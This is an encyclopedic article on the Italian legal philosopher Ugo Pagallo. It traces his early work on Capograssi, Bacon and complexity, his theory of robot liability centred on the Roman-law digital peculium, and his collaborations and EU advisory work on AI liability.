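# Ugo Pagallo: Turin legal philosopher and scholar of robot and AI law

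## Education, early books and the move from legal theory to technology law

Ugo Pagallo (born 1961) is an Italian philosopher of law who has held a chair of jurisprudence at the University of Turin since 2000. Readers outside Italy know him mainly for his work on robots and artificial intelligence, especially *The Laws of Robots* (2013). The book had Japanese and Chinese editions by 2018, according to *Ugo Pagallo*, his profile at the Turin internet research centre Nexa. He came to robots and AI late. By 2013 he had been publishing for more than twenty years, on an Italian theorist of the state, on Francis Bacon, on the sources of law and on the mathematics of complexity.

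Jurisprudence, Pagallo's subject, is the philosophy and general theory of law. It covers what makes a rule a legal rule, where its authority comes from and how lawyers reason with it. The Italian term for it is *filosofia del diritto*, while the *giurisprudenza* in the name of Turin's law department simply means law. Legal informatics covers both the use of computing in law, such as databases of judgments or programs that model legal argument, and the law that governs computing, such as data protection.

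Italian universities often treat legal theory and technology law as closely related, though an English-speaking lawyer would probably consider them far apart. Giovanni Sartor, who later edited books with Pagallo, holds a post in the official discipline of philosophy of law and teaches legal computer science and coding for lawyers, according to his University of Bologna page, *Giovanni Sartor*. Pagallo's courses at the University of Turin include philosophy of law, legal theory, legal informatics, and law and technology. He therefore changed subjects without leaving his department or his discipline.

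### Degrees and posts

The fullest record of Pagallo's career is his *Curriculum Vitae* at Sapienza University of Rome, which he wrote before June 2017, since it lists a congress that month as upcoming. According to the CV, he graduated in law with honours from Bologna in 1983 and joined the Italian bar in 1986. He took his doctorate in philosophy of law at Padua in 1990 and worked there as a researcher from 1991 to 1994. He was an associate professor at Pescara/Chieti from 1994 to 1999, when he took the Turin chair. *Ugo Pagallo*, a biography at CNTI, a Cypriot organisation, gives the same year for Turin. Georgetown Law calls him a former lawyer.

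The CV also lists three national research projects that he directed, and their subjects roughly show how his interests changed. The 2001 project dealt with the masters of twentieth-century Italian legal thought. The 2004 project dealt with subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where a lower one cannot do the job. The 2015 project dealt with the security of service robots.

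### The books of 1990–2005

Pagallo published his first book with the Padua publisher CEDAM in the year of his doctorate. Its title translates as *Ambiguity of the Welfare State*, and its subtitle, as given in Reading Length's list *Ugo Pagallo*, describes it as a study of community and regime in the thought of Giuseppe Capograssi. Capograssi (1889–1956) was a philosopher of law who taught at Padua in the late 1930s. He was concerned with the state all his life, and Mura (2006) traces the theme from an essay of 1918, through books on the crisis of authority (1921) and direct democracy (1922), to a posthumous essay of 1958. By choosing Capograssi as a doctoral student, Pagallo took up the question of what the modern state is and what it does to society.

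The second book, *Homo homini deus* ("man is a god to man", 1995), is an introduction to the legal thought of Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and statesman whose *Novum Organum* (1620) set out a programme for experimental science. Marco Cossutta, a legal philosopher at Trieste, draws on it in *Riflessioni sulla scienza giuridica*, his history of the attempt to make law a science on the model of physics and mathematics. Citing Pagallo, he writes that Bacon wanted knowledge for the sake of power and relied on a single inductive method to separate real knowledge from theology and metaphysics.

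The next part of Cossutta's history contains the problem that Pagallo's later work on complexity takes up. After Bacon comes Hobbes, who treats reasoning as calculation. Just as arithmeticians add numbers, jurists add laws to facts to find out what is just. This calculation requires uniform law, so theorists in this line reduced all of legal life to state legislation, until in the twentieth century Hans Kelsen could equate the state with the legal order. Cossutta thinks they achieved certainty through a drastic simplification, because their model excluded the medieval combination of city statutes, local custom, feudal law and merchant law, which had all relied on one another. The name "legal geometry" for this way of thinking is associated above all with the Padua philosopher Francesco Gentile. Pagallo knew Gentile's critique well and wrote an essay on his philosophy of law, which appeared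 as an appendix to the 2005 edition of one of Gentile's books.

Between his work on Bacon and 2005, Pagallo also published two works of general theory. *Testi e contesti dell'ordinamento giuridico* ("texts and contexts of the legal order") contains six studies. Its second edition, in 1999, added material on the Treaty of Amsterdam, which had just revised the founding treaties of the European Union. *Alle fonti del diritto* ("to the sources of law") followed in 2002 with the Turin publisher Giappichelli. Lawyers use "sources of law" to mean the origins of valid rules, such as constitutions, statutes, custom and judgments, but Pagallo's subtitle, "myth, science, philosophy", indicates a much broader subject.

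In 2005 Pagallo published *Introduzione alla filosofia digitale*, an introduction to digital philosophy subtitled "from Leibniz to Chaitin". Digital philosophy is the family of views on which the world is fundamentally made of discrete information. Gaetano Chiurazzi, in *Numérisation et incommensurabilité*, describes digital ontologies as a revival of the Pythagorean belief that being and whole number coincide. Gregory Chaitin is an American mathematician who spent much of his career at IBM and built a theory of complexity based on the size of computer programs. He traces the idea to Leibniz too. In *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005), he recalls Leibniz's point from 1686 that if a theory may be as complicated as one likes, there is always a theory, so the word becomes meaningless.

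Chaitin turned this remark into a measurement. He defined the complexity of an object, written as a string of bits, as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, and Chaitin calls such a string random. On this view, understanding something means compressing it. In *Compression is Comprehension* (2019), Hector Zenil, a computer scientist who builds on Chaitin, treats the laws of physics as compressed descriptions of nature.

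The theory also sets a limit on proof, which Chaitin explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory Some Recollections* (2007). A program is elegant if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output. Suppose a program P searches all the proofs in some system of axioms until it finds a proof that a program Q, larger than P, is elegant. P then runs Q and returns Q's output. But P is smaller than Q and produces the same output, so Q is not elegant. If the axioms prove only truths, the search can never succeed. From N bits of axioms, nobody can prove the elegance of any program longer than N + c bits, where c is a constant. This result is related to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

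It is easy to see why the theorems would appeal to someone trained on the critique of legal geometry. Hobbes had wanted jurists to reason like geometers, and mathematicians had now proved that the geometers' axiomatic method has limits. But neither theorem proves anything about statutes, because a legal code is not an axiom system of the kind they cover.

In 2006, the centenary of Gödel's birth, Pagallo organised a world conference in Turin called "Gödel's Complexity". In the same year Giappichelli, which had published his introduction to digital philosophy, brought out a collection of Chaitin's papers in Italian. Zenil organised a panel at the University of Vermont in 2008 on whether the universe is random, and prints a photograph from it. The caption places Pagallo between the physicist Paul Davies and Chaitin, with Stephen Wolfram a seat further along, but Zenil's list of the panel's speakers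 does not include Pagallo. Pagallo also kept his interest in Leibniz, and the University of Turin lists a short intellectual biography of Leibniz among his new books for 2016.

### From complexity to networks and machines

By then he was already working in computing and law. He directed Turin's doctoral programme in computer science and law from 2004 to 2006, in the same two or three years as the subsidiarity project and the book on digital philosophy. This overlap makes it hard to date his move from legal theory to technology law, and he probably never stopped being a legal theorist.

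A series of workshops called AICOL, for "AI Approaches to the Complexity of Legal Systems", combined the two interests. The first took place in Beijing on 19 September 2009, at the world congress of the IVR, the international association for legal philosophy. The second followed the same year in Rotterdam at JURIX, a conference for people who build legal knowledge systems. Pagallo edited the joint proceedings with Pompeu Casanovas, Sartor and Gianmaria Ajani, and contributed a chapter.

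In that chapter, *As Law Goes By* (2010), Pagallo explains what he means by complexity in law. He starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between two kinds of order, which Hayek named with Greek words. A *taxis* is designed for a purpose, like an army or a civil code. A *cosmos* grows out of what many people do without anyone planning the result, like a language or a market. Law has both. Parliament enacts a statute, which is *taxis*. Thousands of judges, officials, lawyers and citizens then apply it, cite it, stretch it and work around it, and the resulting pattern is *cosmos*. Pagallo argues that the informational complexity of the law cannot be reduced to the designed part.

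He uses networks to study the other part. The law can be drawn as a network in which each judgment is a point and each citation is a line between two points, and one can then study how the lines are distributed. A handful of judgments may attract most of the citations. No legislature decided that, but a lawyer needs to know those judgments to know what the law is. Pagallo calls this a topological approach, and it shows how a legal system produces information and where that information goes. He separates three levels, information *as* reality, *for* reality and *on* reality. Philosophers of information roughly use the first for a pattern in the world, the second for an instruction that brings something about, and the third for a description. In law, plausible examples are the web of citations, a statute and a textbook, respectively.

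The phrase "not reducible" recalls Chaitin, because a wholly designed legal system would have a short description, the designer's plan, while one that had grown would not. But Pagallo draws on Hayek here and doesn't measure the law's complexity in bits, so he and Chaitin share only an outlook. Another Italian legal theorist, Baldassare Pastore, also describes law as complex. In *The Hermeneutic Theory of Law and the Challenges of Complexity*, he attributes this to the many sources of law, which differ in origin and authority, in a setting that has become fragmented and net-like. His remedy is a theory of interpretation. The two could agree on nearly every fact about modern law, but Pastore would direct a student to the practice of reading and Pagallo to the structure of the network.

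The modest version of Pagallo's thesis is hard to deny, since nobody who has worked with case law thinks that legislators write all of the law. His claim that legal orders emerge "through specific laws of evolution", for which he appeals to recent empirical evidence, is more ambitious and easier to doubt. Courts are designed institutions, with ranks and rules of precedent, and some of the pattern in their citations must come from that design. One would have to separate the effects of design from those of spontaneous growth before attributing the whole pattern to growth. A judge also cannot tell from a pattern, however well confirmed, whether the resulting legal order is just.

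His criticism that most research on AI and law dealt with the *taxis* side has held up better. A typical project of the time turned a body of rules into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines concepts such as "vehicle" and "driver" and how they relate, so that software can draw conclusions. Such a model can represent a statute accurately and still leave out how the statute has changed in use.

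This view of law also extends easily to machines. Hayek was thinking of people, but if a legal system is a network in which information passes from point to point, not every point has to be a person. A program that concludes contracts or filters files also produces legally relevant information, and someone has to decide the legal consequences when it goes wrong. The subtitles of the AICOL volumes reflect the shift. The first, from the workshops of 2009, lists complex systems, the semantic web (web data that machines can interpret), ontologies, argumentation and dialogue. The volume from the third workshop, held in Frankfurt in August 2011, adds ethical challenges and software agents. Pagallo's first papers on robots date from 2010 and 2011, between those two meetings.

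Two more workshops followed in 2013, at Belo Horizonte and Bologna, and a twelfth took place in 2020. The department has also moved towards technology. When the University of Turin advertised for a visiting professor in legal theory, with Pagallo as the contact, it asked for a philosopher of law with a particular interest in artificial intelligence and digitisation.

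## A theory of how law should treat robots

Many lawyers hold that robots raise no new legal issues, because somebody built the machine, owns it or switched it on, and existing law on defective goods, careless owners and broken contracts will identify who has to pay. In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), Pagallo tests this view against criminal law, contracts and torts, meaning wrongs outside contract such as injuring a stranger. He accepts that some cases leave existing law unchanged and that lawyers can settle others by analogy. He is interested in the rest, which legal theorists call "hard cases". For Pagallo, a case is hard when experts disagree about what the terms of the question mean, how they fit together or what role legal principles play.

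Pagallo expects robots to produce hard cases because some of them keep learning after they are sold. In *Even Angels Need the Rules*, a 2016 conference paper, he writes that two robots of the same model may behave quite differently depending on their surroundings and how people train them. Neither the maker nor the owner can then foresee everything the robot will do, and much of liability law depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen.

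In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses "technological exceptionalism" to mean the belief that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law. Pagallo is at most a mild exceptionalist, since he thinks the existing rules work for some robots but not others.

### Persons, agents and tools

Pagallo sorts the cases using the level of abstraction, a method he borrows from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information with whom he later worked. The method is to fix which features of a system one will observe, and what values each can take, before arguing about the system. A mechanic and a tax inspector, for example, can correctly record different things about the same van. Pagallo observes the role that the law gives a robot and the condition under which someone is responsible for what the robot did. He does not include consciousness, so he can discuss a robot's contracts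 without first deciding whether it has a mind.

Pagallo distinguishes three roles a robot could have in law. A legal person has rights and duties of its own, as humans and companies do. An accountable agent can create rights and obligations without being a legal person, for example by making a contract on someone's behalf. Pagallo calls this legal agenthood. A robot may also have no legal standing and only make others responsible, as a dog does when it bites.

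The conditions of responsibility are immunity, strict liability and liability for fault. Immunity usually rests on the rule that there is no crime without a criminal law. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, while damages for fault require intent or carelessness. Pagallo fills the nine resulting cells only with codes, such as SL-2 for the strict liability of an accountable agent, so the entries here are illustrations.

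| | Immunity | Strict liability | Damages for fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot as legal person | The robot breaks no existing rule | The robot pays from its own assets, careful or not | The robot pays because it did wrong |
| Robot as accountable agent | Nobody answers for the deal it made | A fund behind the robot pays, whatever the reason for the loss | The fund pays if the robot fell below a required standard |
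| Robot as source of others' responsibility | No rule covers what the human did | The maker or owner pays, careful or not | The maker, owner or user pays for carelessness |

One of his examples from criminal law is Vital, a program that a Hong Kong venture capital firm named to its board in 2014 to pick investments in therapies for age-related diseases. Suppose Vital picks a bad investment and the firm ends in a fraudulent bankruptcy. Fraud requires intent, and the human directors had none. A prosecutor could charge them over the bankruptcy but could charge nobody with the fraud, unless the legislature made the company or the robot criminally liable. But if no human meant to deceive anyone, one could just as well conclude that no fraud took place and that the company made a bad investment. The law has a gap only where the program misled creditors, for example by producing false figures that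 the directors believed.

In contract law, the typical case is the robo-trader. If a trading program offers goods at a hundredth of their market price and the buyer must have noticed, Pagallo thinks it should be possible to annul the contract, which is the usual remedy for a mistake. A lawyer who sees the program purely as a tool has some trouble justifying annulment, because tools don't make mistakes about price and the owner didn't make one either.

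Tort law would apply if a service robot that had learnt its routes around a house from the family knocked over a visitor. Under a fault rule, the visitor would have to show that someone was careless, which is difficult if nobody could have foreseen the robot's behaviour. Under strict liability, the visitor would have to show only the harm and its cause, much as with a dangerous animal.

### The digital peculium

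Pagallo's best-known proposal belongs in the middle row of the table and draws on Roman law. Roman masters had slaves run shops and ships. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that masters originally took the profits from this trade without being liable for the debts, so outsiders were reluctant to deal with slaves. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually gave creditors ways to sue the master. One such action let creditors recover from the master up to the value of the peculium, the money or property he had granted to the slave.

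A digital peculium would attach such a fund to an AI system. In a hypothetical case, a company gives a program that orders supplies a fund of €50,000. The program breaks a contract, and the supplier loses €80,000. The supplier can collect €50,000 from the fund but cannot recover the remaining €30,000. The company loses the fund but keeps its other assets. The fairness of the scheme depends heavily on whether suppliers can look up the size of the fund beforehand, because they could then refuse the order or ask for a guarantee.

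The details of Roman law change the result considerably. A master could ordinarily deduct whatever the slave owed him before outsiders were paid, so if the agent owed its company €10,000, the supplier would receive only €40,000. If the master knew about the trading, a different legal action ranked him equally with the outside creditors. The €50,000 would then be divided in proportion among claims totalling €90,000, and the supplier would receive about €44,400.

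Some of the praetors' actions had no cap. A master who had ordered the transaction, or had appointed the slave to manage that line of business, owed the full €80,000. A master who had benefited from the contract owed the value of the benefit. If €20,000 of the supplier's loss had turned into goods in the company's warehouse, the company would owe that sum too, and the shortfall would drop to €10,000. Heine and Quintavalla, who credit Pagallo with the digital peculium, therefore regard the peculium as only one part of the Roman scheme. This is awkward for his proposal, because a firm that sets a program to buy its supplies closely resembles a master who has appointed a manager, and a praetor might well have made the firm pay in full.

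Consumers can now use agents that buy things. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to more users, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can make purchases through any account the user connects, so the user's own money is at risk and no separate fund limits the loss.

Some recent writers on AI agents have taken up the peculium, though not always from Pagallo. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a digital peculium in the form of registered capital or insurance, and credits Heine and Quintavalla. It also notes that, unlike a Roman slave, an agent under sanction could copy itself and continue under new credentials. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further than Pagallo and would give AI agents a corporate identity, the "A-corp", with limited liability for the human owners.

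Other proposals keep a human or a company legally responsible. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose a traffic-light system that authorises tasks according to their risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would tie every agent to an identified legal person. Pagallo's term for the middle role, "agent", is also contentious among common lawyers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents in the common-law sense.

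### Electronic persons and four confusions

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a special legal status for robots "in the long run". The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. A group of AI and robotics experts rejected the idea on technical, legal and ethical grounds in an open letter in April 2018. They argued that a robot's legal status could not be based on the model of the natural person, the legal entity or the Anglo-Saxon trust. The Commission's AI plans, published on 25 April 2018, did not mention electronic persons.

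In *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), Pagallo argues that people on both sides of this debate confused agenthood (his "apples") with personhood (his "oranges"). He identifies four versions of the mistake.

Pagallo argues that an entity can make contracts without being a legal person. His example is the European Union, which existed for almost two decades without a legal personality of its own. Some people assume otherwise, and the European Parliament's wording encourages this, because an "electronic person" could be either a full legal person or merely an agent answerable for its dealings.

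Others argue that once robots act as agents, we are morally obliged to recognise them as persons. Pagallo replies that legal systems recognise humans as persons because of their dignity and capacity to suffer, whereas the case for robot agents is that they make trade more efficient. Anyone who wants full personhood for robots must first show that robots meet the usual requirements for it.

Another version of the argument is that treating robots like companies would be efficient. The experts criticize this model in their letter, and Pagallo objects that they leave out alternatives such as registers of artificial agents, insurance and a peculium, which could all make robots accountable without creating a corporation. He correctly adds that the personhood of companies varies between legal systems, but he overstates the point when he writes that companies in civil-law countries cannot be criminally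 responsible, since France and the Netherlands both prosecute them.

The remaining mistake is to infer that robots cannot be legal persons because they cannot answer for the harm they do. Small children are legal persons although they answer for very little, and New Zealand has given personhood to the Whanganui River. Pagallo concludes that whether something can be held accountable doesn't determine whether it can be a legal person.

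In *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, Pagallo (2018) accepts the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's point that conceptual grounds alone cannot rule out robots ever being persons. He objects that current robots are not self-conscious and do not suffer. Saudi Arabia's decision to make the robot Sophia a citizen in October 2017 reminded him of Caligula, who planned to make his horse a senator.

### Liability shields and emptied accounts

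Distinguishing agents from persons does not answer the critics' most serious objection, which applies to both. In a 2017 article that Pagallo quotes at length, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant feared that humans would use robots to escape liability. They cited the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin and which ran out of money in 1985. In 1989 the House of Lords refused to let its creditors recover from the member states because the Council was a separate legal person. A software company could use a robot to shield itself in the same way.

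They also feared that a robot might be unable to compensate its victims. A legislature might require the maker to put money in the robot's account, but that money could easily be withdrawn. Nor would the threat of prison deter the robot. The same problems apply to the purchasing agent with its €50,000, although nobody calls it a person. The company could withdraw the profits every evening while the agent took on larger and larger orders.

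*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) raises the same worry, that the more independent agency people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a California statute that bars a related defense, that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

Pagallo concedes that the liability shield is a danger. He answers that people also escape responsibility under existing law when so many humans and programs contribute to a decision that no court can single one out. Registers, insurance and funds are supposed to prevent this. He writes that whether they can keep robots accountable is "an empirical issue".

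This is a fairly good reply to the problem of emptied accounts, because a regulator can count how often funds run dry and raise the minimum. It does much less about the shield. In the example, the supplier is €30,000 short because the rule puts the loss there, and no experiment can establish whether the supplier ought to bear it. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann 2021), a paper modelled on Pagallo's, offers a better answer, which is that the law can hold an AI system and the humans behind it responsible together, so nobody needs to be shielded. But then the company pays the €30,000, and the peculium loses the limit on liability that made it attractive to Roman masters.

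Pagallo's example of shared self-driving cars suggests another solution. Italy has a public fund for victims of road accidents in addition to compulsory insurance, and he imagines a digital peculium, built into the car system, as its counterpart. Such a fund would provide extra money for victims and need not cap what anyone owes, so Bryson and her co-authors would have much less to object to. The 2018 papers call both arrangements a peculium without distinguishing them, although one mainly protects owners and the other mainly protects victims.

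Some critics would rather not use Roman law as a starting point, and Pagallo himself had early doubts. He took the comparison between slaves and software from Andrew Katz's 2008 article *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, but in the abstract of an early paper he advised using it cautiously, since Roman law was much more complex than robotics experts made it appear. An Italian monograph, *Diritto romano e intelligenza artificiale*, has a section headed "the overused analogy". The philosopher David Gunkel objects on moral grounds, arguing in *Robot Rights* (2018) that even if robots feel nothing, a new slavery could harm the people who act as masters and communities that have lived through slavery. Pagallo borrows an accounting device from Roman slavery without defending the institution, so this objection applies more to his vocabulary than to his proposal.

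Andrea Bertolini, an Italian private-law scholar, would not treat robots as legal agents. In *Robots as Products* (2013) he argues that existing robots are things, and that lawmakers should start from product liability and depart from it only where there is a good policy reason to do so for a particular kind of robot. Pagallo objects that a product must be defective before its maker is liable, and that it is unclear whether behaviour learnt after the sale is a defect. Legislators can fix this by amending the product rules, as the EU has since tried to do, so Bertolini's approach looks simpler for injuries. It helps less with contracts, where a program may work perfectly and still commit its owner to something the owner never wanted.

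### Trying out the rules

Pagallo ends both 2018 papers by advising lawmakers to drop the idea of full personhood for robots in the medium term, take new forms of accountability seriously, and test them before making them general law. He relies on the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules govern conduct, for instance by making a drone's owner pay for the damage it does. Secondary rules govern, among other things, how officials create and change primary rules, and Pagallo wants to use them to find out which primary rules work.

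His reason is that strict liability can create a vicious circle. It is meant to make people hesitate before using a risky machine, and it does. But if few people use the machine, nobody learns how often it does harm, and insurers cannot calculate a premium. Without that information, it is also hard to decide how large a peculium should be. Pagallo's standard example of a rule that stifles testing is the very detailed drone regulation that Italy's civil aviation authority issued in 2015.

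One way to experiment with regulation is to let jurisdictions compete. Seven American states had laws on self-driving cars in 2016, and 21 had them by February 2018. Pagallo sees drawbacks, since manufacturers that sell everywhere may build to the strictest standard, and differing rules can fragment a market.

He is more enthusiastic about Japan's Tokku, special zones where researchers test robots among ordinary people under relaxed rules. The Cabinet Office approved the first in November 2003, for Fukuoka and Kitakyushu, and it dealt with road traffic law. Later zones dealt with radio law in Kansai (2005), privacy in Kyoto (2008), safety governance and taxation in Tsukuba (2011) and motorway traffic in Sagami (2013).

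The zones on Pagallo's list don't cover contract law, so they provide little evidence about whether a digital peculium would work. Testing one would require courts willing to enforce the cap and suppliers willing to deal with agents on those terms. The trial would also have to run long enough for some of the funds to fail.

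## Collaborators, editorships and advisory work

Special zones for testing AI also appear in a policy paper that Pagallo published in 2018 with Luciano Floridi and eleven others. Apart from his fellow editors on the AICOL volumes, his most frequent collaborators have been Floridi, Massimo Durante and Woodrow Barfield. He has also served on expert groups for the European Commission and other bodies, but it is much harder to tell what he personally contributed to them.

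### Luciano Floridi

According to CNTI, Pagallo belonged to the Onlife Initiative from 2011 to 2013. The Commission's digital department, DG Connect, organised this group of scholars, and Floridi chaired it. Floridi had coined "onlife" for a life so connected that it no longer makes sense to ask whether a person is online or offline. The thirteen members, including the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, spent 2012 rethinking concepts such as privacy, ownership and responsibility to suit such a life.

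They released the *Onlife Manifesto* in Brussels on 8 February 2013, hoping to start a debate on how digital technology affects public spaces, politics and what people expect of policymakers. According to a note, the members alone are responsible for the manifesto's views, which are not the EU's official opinion. In *Attention, please!*, a commentary from the following month, Züger (2013) gives the manifesto's key question as what it means to be human in a hyperconnected era.

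The group saw a general shift from separate things to interactions, processes and networks. This resembles Pagallo's 2010 description of law as a network, but Floridi thinks along similar lines, so the idea could have come from either of them. Pagallo's own contribution is easier to identify in the project's book, which Springer published in 2015. He wrote a short commentary for it and a chapter called "Good Onlife Governance", whose subtitle Georgetown Law gives as "On Law, Spontaneous Orders, and Design". "Spontaneous order" is Hayek's usual English term for a *cosmos*. "Design" probably refers to rules that engineers build into a product, such as default privacy settings. Pagallo had been publishing on that subject since 2011.

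The 2018 paper came out of AI4People, a forum on the social impact of AI that the European institute Atomium launched that February. Floridi again chaired the scientific committee. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six earlier statements on AI ethics and condensed their 47 principles into five. Four come from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The fifth, "explicability", requires that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it. Floridi and his colleagues were impressed by how much the six statements overlapped, but some agreement was to be expected because all six came from organisations based in North America or Europe.

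The paper's twenty recommendations are more specific. One is that the EU should fund "lawfully de-regulated special zones" for testing AI, and it mentions the Japanese Tokku and German test roads. Pagallo had been recommending such zones for some time and may well have suggested including them, although the paper doesn't attribute its recommendations to individuals.

Another recommendation, which fits his theory less well, is to create a way to compensate people harmed by AI, with a clear allocation of accountability "to humans and/or organisations", and compulsory insurance for some kinds of AI. Pagallo also favours insurance, but this wording leaves little room for a robot being liable for its own contracts and paying from its own fund. He signed it anyway, so the joint papers are not a reliable guide to his personal position.

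### Massimo Durante and work on outer space

In 2012 Pagallo and his Turin colleague Durante edited *Manuale d'informatica giuridica e diritto delle nuove tecnologie*, a multi-author handbook on legal informatics and the law of new technologies, published by UTET. Georgetown Law lists their joint papers on the right to be forgotten (2014), the automation of law (2016) and, with Shara Monteleone, the internet of things (2017). Durante's name comes first on the handbook but Pagallo's comes first on these papers, so Pagallo was probably their lead author. The two also published papers in 2022 and 2025 as part of the debate on EU regulation.

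Pagallo wrote a 2018 paper with Eleonora Bassi and Marco Crepaldi about blockchains and the right to erasure in EU data protection law. A blockchain is a shared record in which each new block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone deletes a name from an old block, the fingerprints stop matching, which is how users detect tampering. The right to erasure can therefore require a change that blockchains are designed to prevent.

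Pagallo and Tommaso Agnoloni also published three papers in 2015 and 2016 that apply the network approach to the case law of the Italian Constitutional Court. Two of the titles refer to the court's "power laws", the statistical term for a very uneven distribution of links.

Bassi and Durante then joined Pagallo in writing about space. In *The Normative Challenges of AI in Outer Space* (2023), they argue that AI and outer space are each unusual enough to change the standards by which courts and legislators judge technology. They expect special standards for AI in space, which might be stricter or more flexible than those on Earth, or might treat humans and robots equally.

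A surgical robot on a flight to Mars would be a good example. A radio signal can take more than twenty minutes to arrive, so no surgeon on Earth could take over. Lawmakers might therefore require the robot to be more reliable than one in a hospital, or they might accept a less reliable one because the crew would otherwise have no surgeon at all. Under a principle of equality, they would hold it to the standard of a human doctor on board. The hard part is choosing between these standards, and the paper's general thesis is compatible with all of them.

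Pagallo alone wrote the book that followed, *The New Laws of Outer Space* (2024). According to the International Law Association's notice, he argues that the traditional focus on satellite communications, space services and the ownership of celestial resources is too narrow. He would add cybersecurity, environmental law, data governance and consumer protection. Consumer protection is relevant because companies already sell seats on space flights.

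### Woodrow Barfield

Barfield has been a professor of engineering and a visiting professor of law, and he edited a standard work on wearable computers before writing about AI. The *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Barfield and Pagallo, 2018) brought together specialists from many branches of law. Pagallo wrote his chapter, on AI and criminal law, with Serena Quattrocolo.

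A second edition followed in June 2025. The bookseller Akademika lists 31 chapters in four parts. The title of the third part, "Crimes, contracts, and torts", is also the subtitle of *The Laws of Robots*. Pagallo contributed the chapter "Three paradigms in the legal governance of AI", on power, convenience and prestige. His former AICOL co-editors Sartor and Casanovas also wrote for this edition.

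The *Advanced Introduction to Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a short textbook that Barfield and Pagallo wrote themselves. It has a chapter on legal personality and, according to FIU Law's *eResources Spotlight*, compares the law of the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. The publisher quotes a review by Carolin Kemper, who recommends the book to law students and non-lawyers as "a great starting point".

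For their third project, *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), Barfield and Pagallo added an editor, Yueh-Hsuan Weng of Kyushu University in Japan. The book has 46 chapters on what happens when people deal with robots that talk, show emotion and look human. Pagallo wrote the chapter on humanoid healthcare robots in outer space, and wrote the introduction and conclusion with his co-editors. Durante contributed a chapter on trust.

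Barfield (2024), introducing the handbook on the publisher's blog, thinks AI may reach general intelligence by mid-century and then surpass humans. The editors' joint conclusion includes a diagram of regulation before and after the "singularity", the point at which machines would overtake us. Pagallo's own 2018 papers on robots dealt with matters much closer to the present.

He also edits *Digitalica*, a book series from the Turin publisher Giappichelli, according to his CV at Sapienza.

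### The 2019 report on liability for AI

Pagallo's best documented advisory role is his membership of the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The Commission set up the group in March 2018 and split it into two formations, one for the existing directive on defective products and one for new technologies. Pagallo was one of sixteen members of the new technologies formation. The Commission asked them whether existing liability rules suited AI, advanced robotics and connected devices, and told them to leave contracts aside. They met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and worked through examples such as self-driving cars, smart homes and drones.

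Their report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, was published on 21 November 2019, according to Inside Privacy. The eighth of its 34 findings is that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes. The experts argue that existing people and organisations can generally be held liable for the harm, even when the machine is fully autonomous. Where they can't, the experts say legislators should write new rules for people before creating a new category of legal person.

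The experts also argue that if a self-driving car were liable in place of its operator, someone would have to insure the car or give it assets. If that money ran out, the victim would turn to whoever benefits from the car, just as creditors of a company with no assets try to recover from its owners. If the car could pay everything that existing insurance pays, its legal personality would be a formality.

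Pagallo had reached the same conclusion about personality in 2018, and the experts cite his *Apples, oranges, robots* when they write that legal personality makes sense only if it helps the law cope with new technology. But all sixteen experts made the finding, and their reasons differ from his. They do not use his distinction between persons and agents, and their argument about money applies to both. If a digital peculium caps liability, some victims are not fully compensated, and if it covers every loss, it adds little to compulsory insurance. Pagallo could reply that the peculium is mainly useful for contracts, which the Commission had excluded. The experts also took no position on whether an AI such as Vital could sit on a company board.

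The report is closer to Pagallo's views on funds for accident victims. It recommends compulsory insurance where the potential harm is serious or frequent, and a fund for damage by uninsured or unidentified machines, on the model of motor insurance. Pagallo had imagined much the same fund for shared self-driving cars.

The experts also want producers to be strictly liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as the producers still control updates. That answers part of Pagallo's objection to relying on product liability. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a household robot that picked up a dangerous habit from the family without any update. The experts consider strict operator liability poorly suited to smart home appliances, so a victim might still have to prove fault.

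For robots and vehicles that move in public spaces and can do significant harm, the experts recommend strict liability for whoever benefits from the machine and controls its risk. In their 34 findings, they do not recommend the test zones that Pagallo proposed as a remedy for the chilling effect of such rules.

In 2021, Andrea Bertolini, who prefers to start from product liability, and Francesca Episcopo criticised the report for covering too many different technologies at once. They also argued that its distinction between high-risk and low-risk applications could make the law uncertain. The first objection is fair, because a cleaning robot and a cryptocurrency have little in common, but the experts conceded that no single solution would suit every risk.

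### Other advisory work and Italian posts

Pagallo also belonged to the Commission's steering group on drones, according to the Swiss legal publisher Weblaw, which doesn't describe his role. The group worked on how civil drones could share European airspace with other aircraft, and published a roadmap in June 2013. Pagallo had written about the civilian use of unmanned vehicles in 2012. He later assessed robotics proposals for Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme.

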